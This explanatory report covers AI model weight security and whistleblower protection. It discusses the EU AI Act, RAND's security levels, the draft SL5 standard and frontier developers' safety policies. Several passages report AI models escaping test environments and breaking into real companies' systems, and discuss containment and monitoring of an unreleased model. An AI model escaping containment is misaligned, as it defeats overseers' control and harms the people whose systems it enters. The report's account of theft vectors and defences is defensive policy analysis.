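Unreleased models are another weak point. The AI Act's text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An employee who reports a dangerous model that her company uses only internally may therefore struggle to name the rule the company is breaking. SB 53, though narrow, explicitly covers risks from internal use.

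### Inside the company, to an authority or in public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the sender within a further three months what they have done about it. Employees can instead report directly to a national authority, which must normally answer within three months, or six in justified cases. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office get the same protection.

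The directive also protects some public disclosures, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly do. An employee who goes public about a breach must meet one of these conditions:

- She has already reported it to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
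- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an official report would bring retaliation or has little chance of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

A concealed theft of model weights could meet the second condition because it is irreversible. But a whistleblower is protected only for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. She could tell a journalist that the developer had hidden a theft, but would struggle to justify publishing the thief's method. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies for a similar protection.

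### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission launched an online tool for insiders in November 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. For the first eight months, users had confidentiality but no automatic legal protection against retaliation.

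The tool matters because other routes to the AI Office are narrower. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints form requires a name and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Another channel covers those duties but is open only to companies that build products on someone else's model. A member of the public with evidence of a developer's weak security can't use either channel to report it.

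AIWI, Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, says the AI Office can assess a concern and give feedback even if the concern involves no violation of the law. An insider could therefore use the tool properly and still lack protection if the danger she reported involved no violation. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use, so outsiders can't judge whether insiders trust it.

### What Article 55 requires

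Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity against theft and misuse, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025). *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

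Article 55 goes further than SB 53 because it makes inadequate security a breach even if the company describes that security honestly. The Future of Life Institute uses a report of inadequate security as its example of what the directive protects. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security would fit the example well if an employee in the EU sent it today.

It is difficult to determine what counts as "adequate" security. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the standard. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for each company to state a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects.

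The Code doesn't expressly mention foreign intelligence services, the attackers who most worried Aschenbrenner. A company could hardly claim not to expect attacks from them, but it still decides how strong an attack to prepare for. RAND's five-level scale, by contrast, defines the attackers in advance.

ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists some of the basic measures, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing devices and accounts. The Code also asks companies to keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, and run background checks on people who could gain access to them. Companies can choose other measures that achieve the same result.

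A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. As open models improve, however, the commitment covers fewer models.

The Code has a stricter reporting rule for theft than SB 53 does. A company that discovers a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, should tell the AI Office within five days. The California developer that hid a theft because nobody was injured would break this commitment if it had signed the Code.

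Signatories also promise to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks from their models. The promise not to retaliate concerns risks, so it could cover a researcher whose warning doesn't describe a breach of the law. But she could not necessarily sue her employer for breaking it.

### Who signed the Code

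OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. Its staff in the EU can still rely on the directive, but they aren't covered by the Code's broader promise about reports of risk.

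### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a €600 million fine, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

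The Commission used the powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it had questioned around 10 developers of the most advanced models on safety and security, and around 20 other companies on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms received questions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the security requests covered how developers protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release.

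The companies replied to the requests, but accounts differ on whether they had to. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) calls the requests binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the act's rules for AI systems let companies ignore a simple request but allow fines for a misleading reply, while the rules for general-purpose models also allow fines for ignoring a request.

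On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Even so, Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Whistleblowers can help the Commission learn of incidents that employees know about, but not of those that nobody has noticed.

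Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies could point to the exemption for testing before release. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the models broke into real companies' systems. But the act seems to refer to planned trials, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as one. The answer will also help determine which whistleblower reports about unreleased models concern a breach.

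The AI Office is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which makes it less likely to misread a technical warning as the SEC did with Madoff. However, access to a model mainly shows what the model can do, not whether a thief could copy its weights. Testing for that would require something closer to the NRC's mock attacks. By early November, Virkkunen was still describing a formal investigation as a possible next step.

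### The UK's broader test

The directive doesn't apply in the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The company's London staff rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers several kinds of wrongdoing and danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger need not involve a breach of the law or threaten more than one person. A worker must reasonably believe that the information she reports tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest.

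The danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely" to occur, and in 2003 an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. This could be a problem for a researcher who thinks a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Her best argument is that a 2% chance of mass death already endangers people, even if the catastrophe itself is improbable.

The act protects employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not volunteers or people who run their own businesses. It voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, and tribunals can award unlimited compensation for dismissal. Workers can go to the press only under strict conditions, for example if they reasonably expect retaliation or a cover-up and their disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances.

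The UK also lacks a single AI regulator to receive such reports. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could understand a technical warning, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model.

### How far the laws reach into California

The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco can therefore know of a breach of Article 55 and report it to the AI Office. However, the Future of Life Institute says the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people whose professional relationship with the company is governed by EU law, which would usually exclude someone hired in California to work there.

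British law has a similar limit. The danger a whistleblower reports can be anywhere in the world, but her job must normally have a strong connection with Great Britain for the law to protect her. An engineer whom DeepMind sends from London to California for six months might keep her protection, while a colleague hired in California probably would not have it.

California law may not protect the engineer if she reports a violation of the AI Act, because Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of federal, state and local law, and the Act is none of these. She would do better to also report an American violation, such as a breach of the security framework her company published under SB 53, to the state's Attorney General. AIWI notes that US-based staff may also qualify for SEC whistleblower protection, but only through a separate procedure.

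The Code's promise not to retaliate isn't expressly limited to workers in Europe. If a signatory dismissed the engineer for writing to Brussels, the AI Office could ask the company for an explanation, but it could not order a California employer to reinstate her. Her main protection would be the tool's anonymity, but the company may soon identify her if only a few colleagues knew what she reported.

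## RAND's five security levels and the SL5 standard

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company decide how strong an attack to prepare for. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives companies and governments a common scale for that decision. It defines five classes of attacker and lists the defences a developer would probably need against each. A task force has since drafted a standard for the highest level, and RAND has extended the scale to cover the research ideas behind model weights.

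### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others had previously worked for such companies. The rest were government security specialists, security experts from other companies and two specialists in insider threats.

With their help, the researchers defined five classes of attacker by skill, resources and existing access. The table gives the definitions as they appear in RAND's later report on research ideas, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

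| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
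| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL1 and SL2, but a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and between SL4 and SL5. The SL3 figures don't fit insiders, because a disgruntled researcher has much less money than a criminal group but already has access. RAND groups insiders with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment.

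The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. They included an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world, if several experts testified to secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

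The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. The researchers generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it should stop. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for state attackers, so a company worried only about criminals could leave those eight aside.

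### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, access logs and some encryption, much of which comes with modern cloud services. RAND considers it adequate against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, a company applies good practice everywhere, since one forgotten system can let an attacker in. It keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy. Outside reviewers test its defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

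SL3 is meant to reduce that risk. The company stores the weights centrally, gives fewer people access and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Staff can use the weights only through interfaces hardened against copying. An elite outside team with full knowledge of the systems' design tests them by attacking them, and employees have a programme for reporting security risks.

At SL4, the company must assume that attackers know of software flaws nobody else has discovered, so it stops relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One important measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 also includes hardware limits on how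 much data can leave the system, tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors.

SL5 requires the weights to stay on a physically isolated network, with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers. Everyone who enters the site must be supervised, and protection must match what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It describes the first four as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

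The upper levels also require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-five chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 4% with two layers and 0.16% with four. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which they are not if a single administrator can switch them all off.

### A draft standard for the top level

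*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of SL5 that companies would have to start on years in advance. The draft (version 0.1) comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. Participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

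The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes it more likely that companies could carry out the measures. It also means that people from the companies the standard would bind helped write it.

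The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds requirements for a particular use. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay directs companies to apply this control especially to operations on their most sensitive models. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must hold the company's highest clearance.

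The draft has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. The controls cover only measures with long lead times, so a company that met all 43 would still need many others to reach SL5.

The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its main example is a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a model is easier to isolate than one that has to serve customers over the internet.

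Under the draft, the company would run a closed network for developing and using these models. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. AI systems could run research experiments elsewhere on the closed network, where the rules on code are looser.

### Why preparation takes years

The closed network needs buildings whose rooms follow the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence, with soundproofing, alarms, double-door entrances and shielding to contain electronic signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. The rooms could have no windows or wireless devices. A company can't easily add all this to an existing data centre, because much of it is built into the walls and the power supply.

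The chip requirements are harder still to meet. The standard calls for AI chips that protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer they sit in. Manufacturers must design such features before they finalise a chip, so a company that asks for them later will have to wait for a new generation. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected part of the host computer's main processor for some of this security, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks.

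*AI Security Priorities* calls for research on dedicated hardware to protect weights where today's confidential computing isn't secure enough. It describes protection against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

Vetting staff also takes time. The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The company would rescreen them every 13 months. But a private employer can't search government records the way an intelligence agency can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

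### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The draft's last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It should make theft impractically slow even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection is limited to one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about 185 days, even if the thief could use the whole connection. At four bytes per token, the same connection could carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each.

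If the company wanted 6,000 agents, it would need ten times the capacity, and the minimum time for a theft would fall to 18.5 days. It could avoid some of the increase by keeping the agents' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful with little disruption to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the figures above, who is right seems to depend on how large the model is and how much the company needs it to write.

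A ten-kilobyte description of a training method, by contrast, would leave through the same connection in less than a tenth of a second.

### Why research ideas are harder to guard

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a similar scale for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as new model designs, training methods or ways of cleaning data. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer that stole a year's worth of progress at that rate could train an equivalent model with roughly a third of the computing power.

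A stolen insight can improve every model a thief trains afterwards. Unlike stolen weights, though, it doesn't give the thief a working model, and using it may take a lot of computing power, data and engineering talent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate how much good techniques can be worth. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power. But the company's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The case also shows that a capable rival can develop its own techniques, so an insight may lose its value even if nobody steals it.

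A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but a single research insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Workshop participants said even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report. Six are new, including former employees who take knowledge with them and outsiders who draw information out of staff in conversation. Experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because they exploit mistakes by the company's people and need little skill.

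The report's five insight security levels use the same attackers as the levels for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation:

- The first level adds only a few measures to the basic security of SL1.
- The second restricts sensitive research to the teams that need it, and introduces exit procedures for departing staff and protection for whistleblowers.
- The third creates formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement, and monitors employees for unusual behaviour.
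- The fourth adds shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish and a duty to report personal relationships.
- The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and keeps anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It may even require living quarters on site.

Whistleblower protection sensibly comes before the confidentiality agreements and monitoring that could make reporting harder. A company could also choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its research ideas.

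### How strong the evidence is

Both scales rest on expert judgement. Neither team measured how often attackers break into companies at each level, and public records would not have helped much. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the publicly known cases understate the danger, but readers can't examine the other cases and have to trust the interviewees about them.

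The experts agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 should include but disagreed about fundamentals at the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A rough average of these views can hide the disagreement.

The evidence for the insight levels is thinner. It comes mainly from yes-or-no ratings by 20 experts, which the researchers converted into a five-point scale. Participants' views also varied with their professional background. Those from intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost.

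A security level is also a poor measure of a company's risk over a year, because it is defined in terms of single operations. The leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If ten of them targeted the same developer and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, assuming the operations were independent.

No public test certifies that a company has reached any of the levels. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have had to face mock attacks based on a threat that their regulator defines.

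Mock attacks on AI companies would provide better but still limited evidence. If a hired team tried ten times to copy a dummy set of weights and failed every time, the risk could still be fairly high, because a team with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 5% of the time. Testing is harder still at SL5, because no testing company could imitate 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars and several years to spend. A claim to have reached SL5 would therefore always depend partly on judgement.

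Even without such tests, a regulator can use the scale to ask a company which attackers it has prepared for and which of the listed measures it has left out. If the company claims SL3 but keeps copies of the weights on researchers' laptops, an inspector can tell from that alone that the claim is false.

### The cost to research

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Neither report estimates how much these measures would slow research.

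Good design, such as SL3's hardened interfaces, can reduce the burden of security. The draft standard also leaves less sensitive models outside the enclaves, so researchers can work with them more freely.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several distant data centres. They are looking for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be made secure enough to relax the rule.

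The task force also replies that companies can prepare now and accept the daily restrictions only when they need them. Like insurance, this means paying for something the company may never use, in this case buildings and chips. But six months is a long time to activate SL5 if a model improves faster than expected, and a company that waits for clear evidence of danger may start too late.

Government support could spread the cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a US national programme on secure hardware, software, staff and facilities. He wants it to give the government and industry the option of SL5 if protection from the most capable states becomes strategically important. Shared technology would also weaken a company's excuse that strong security would put it behind its rivals.

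### Who controls a closely guarded model

Strict security could concentrate power. If a model can do the work of thousands of researchers and only a few dozen people can use it, those people gain a large advantage over everyone else. If the government helps vet staff, officials could also gain a say in who works on the most capable models. Smaller developers may be unable to afford SL5.

But weak security wouldn't distribute that power fairly. A theft would most likely benefit the attackers skilled enough to carry it out, such as intelligence agencies and criminal groups, and they have no reason to share the model with the public.

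The rule that two people must approve sensitive operations could stop a single executive from secretly copying a model, but not two people who agreed to misuse it. The draft standard is meant to protect models from theft and sabotage, and doesn't settle what their owners may do with them. Companies would need separate rules for that, enforced by someone outside the company.

The case for secrecy is weaker for research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't take a position on which insights companies should protect, and they call the wider effects of sharing them highly contested. For example, a technique that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons easier to develop.

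### Whether open models make the effort pointless

RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. It therefore accepts part of the argument that strong security for a closed model may be wasteful if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, will soon be as good.

If open models trail closed ones by four months, someone who stole every new closed model would stay four months ahead of people who waited for open ones. If the models could find serious software flaws, preventing theft would give the companies responsible for that software those four months to fix them. The delay would achieve much less if nobody used the time.

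Comparing released models can also understate the gap. If a company used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after the release, a thief who stole the model when internal use began would be ten months ahead of open models. The SL5 standard is mainly meant to protect such unreleased models.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

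A rival can sometimes copy part of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the model's developer sells access to it, each question may look like ordinary use.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and its security levels include some defences against it, such as limits on how many answers one account can obtain. Experts agreed that they were very unsure how well such measures work. A determined rival could spread its questions over many accounts, and strict limits would also affect honest customers with large projects.

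Distillation still gives a rival less than stealing the weights would, because the rival has to pay for its own training and learns only from the answers it receives. The rival also can't query a model that the company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues still count such a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival who obtained enough of them could use them for distillation. Isolation can therefore protect an internal model from both theft and distillation, but a company that sells access to its best model has to monitor how customers use it as well as guard the weights.

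## What AI companies promise on security and who checks it

Companies have mostly written their own security commitments instead of adopting RAND's scale. Anthropic's main standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. One part limits misuse and the other protects model weights. Anthropic activated both when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

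### Which thieves Anthropic set out to stop

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states the company's aim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make these excluded attackers much more dangerous.

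That reasoning is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists, but weaker if the state passes the model to a group that has none.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the activation, Anthropic changed how the standard treats employees by amending a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard. Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as a minor revision. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

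Whether an insider counts as basic or sophisticated depends on their access rather than their skill. The standard therefore covers a receptionist with a talent for hacking, who is a basic insider, but not an engineer who lacks that talent and has the right permissions, who is a sophisticated one. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic argued that the weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. That makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

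### What the company put in place

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This makes theft harder for the insiders the standard doesn't cover, though Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop them.

Other controls let only approved software run on staff computers and require extra reviews of changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also plants decoys to detect intruders. Partners that host its models must have equivalent protections.

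The most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected, so the limits did not yet provide that protection in May 2025. To do this work, the company had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect attacks.

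The standard expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. This is one of the few commitments that an outsider with access to the staff list could check quickly.

### How the 2026 rewrite loosened the commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

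Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ greatly on security. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people might misuse them. ASL-3 does not cover targeted attacks by states.

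Anthropic still promises to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model that could help design a new pathogen but fell short of that threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

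The company argues that one developer's pause may not make the world safer if less careful developers continue. This is a serious argument, and publishing the gap between its plans and its recommendations is more candid than hiding it. But the old promise gave employees who wanted better security a powerful argument, because the company could not proceed without that security. Under the new policy, they have to persuade the company on the merits each time.

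Anthropic also publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before that deadline.

One roadmap goal shows how hard such promises are to judge from outside. In February 2026 Anthropic proposed simulating a small research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In April it set a May deadline for the first phase, which consisted of an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary cost analysis. It postponed the deadline to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

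In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company had built prototypes and an inventory of controls and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on physical security. Since the first phase only required an inventory and cost analysis, calling it complete may be fair. But Anthropic made that judgement itself, and outsiders can question it only because the company keeps its old goals online.

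### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the others

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of such safety policies in 2023. Twelve developers had published one by the time METR released a later edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links protections to levels of dangerous capability. Its April update introduced "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The analysis considers the new level an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

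Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability must have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The second rule matters for theft because someone could steal a model long before its release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance they should provide. An employee who thinks the company's security is too weak has no clear standard to compare it with.

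| Company | What triggers stronger protection | Attackers and RAND level | Who decides and who checks | If protection falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage or automated research | ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to weight systems and targeted state attacks; SL4 is a recommendation to the industry for the most dangerous models | Chief executive and a responsible officer decide; outsiders review procedure about once a year | Firm promise to delay only in two competitive situations |
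| Google DeepMind | Capability levels linked to severe risks | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers; SL2 with additions | Mainly the company itself | Largely a matter of internal judgement |
| OpenAI | "High" capability before release, "Critical" during development | No stated level of assurance for safeguards | Internal group advises, leadership decides, board committee oversees | No release until OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently small |

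The EU's Code of Practice commits xAI, but not Meta, to stating which attackers its defences should stop.

The first real test of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold came on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

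OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. A pause sets a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence of commitment than a new paragraph in a policy. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of which controls it had tightened and whether they worked.

Containment also differs from the security that RAND's scale measures, because it is meant to stop a model from escaping rather than to stop people from stealing its weights. Limits on outgoing data can help with both, but a background check on an engineer does nothing to contain a model. Confirming that Astra couldn't escape its test environment would therefore not show that its weights were safe from a spy.

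### What an auditor would need to see

A policy describes how a company intends to protect its weights. To check whether it does so, an auditor would need at least:

- a list of every copy of the weights, including copies held by cloud providers and other partners
- records of who requested access, who approved it and when it ended
- every exception to the rules, with the reason for it and the date it expires
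- the limits on outgoing data throughout the year, including any periods when someone raised them or turned them off
- permission to attack the system and to interview staff without their managers present.

Exceptions deserve particular attention because a company can have a good rule and still let people work around it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Such exceptions are normal for a growing company, but an auditor who read only the two-person approval rule would miss them.

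Suppose a company records 5,000 requests for access to its weights in a year, and 25 of them had no proper second approval. An auditor who checks 100 requests at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 25. Checking 600 would raise that chance to about 96%. But if an engineer can reach the weights by a route that leaves no record, even checking all 5,000 requests would not reveal that access.

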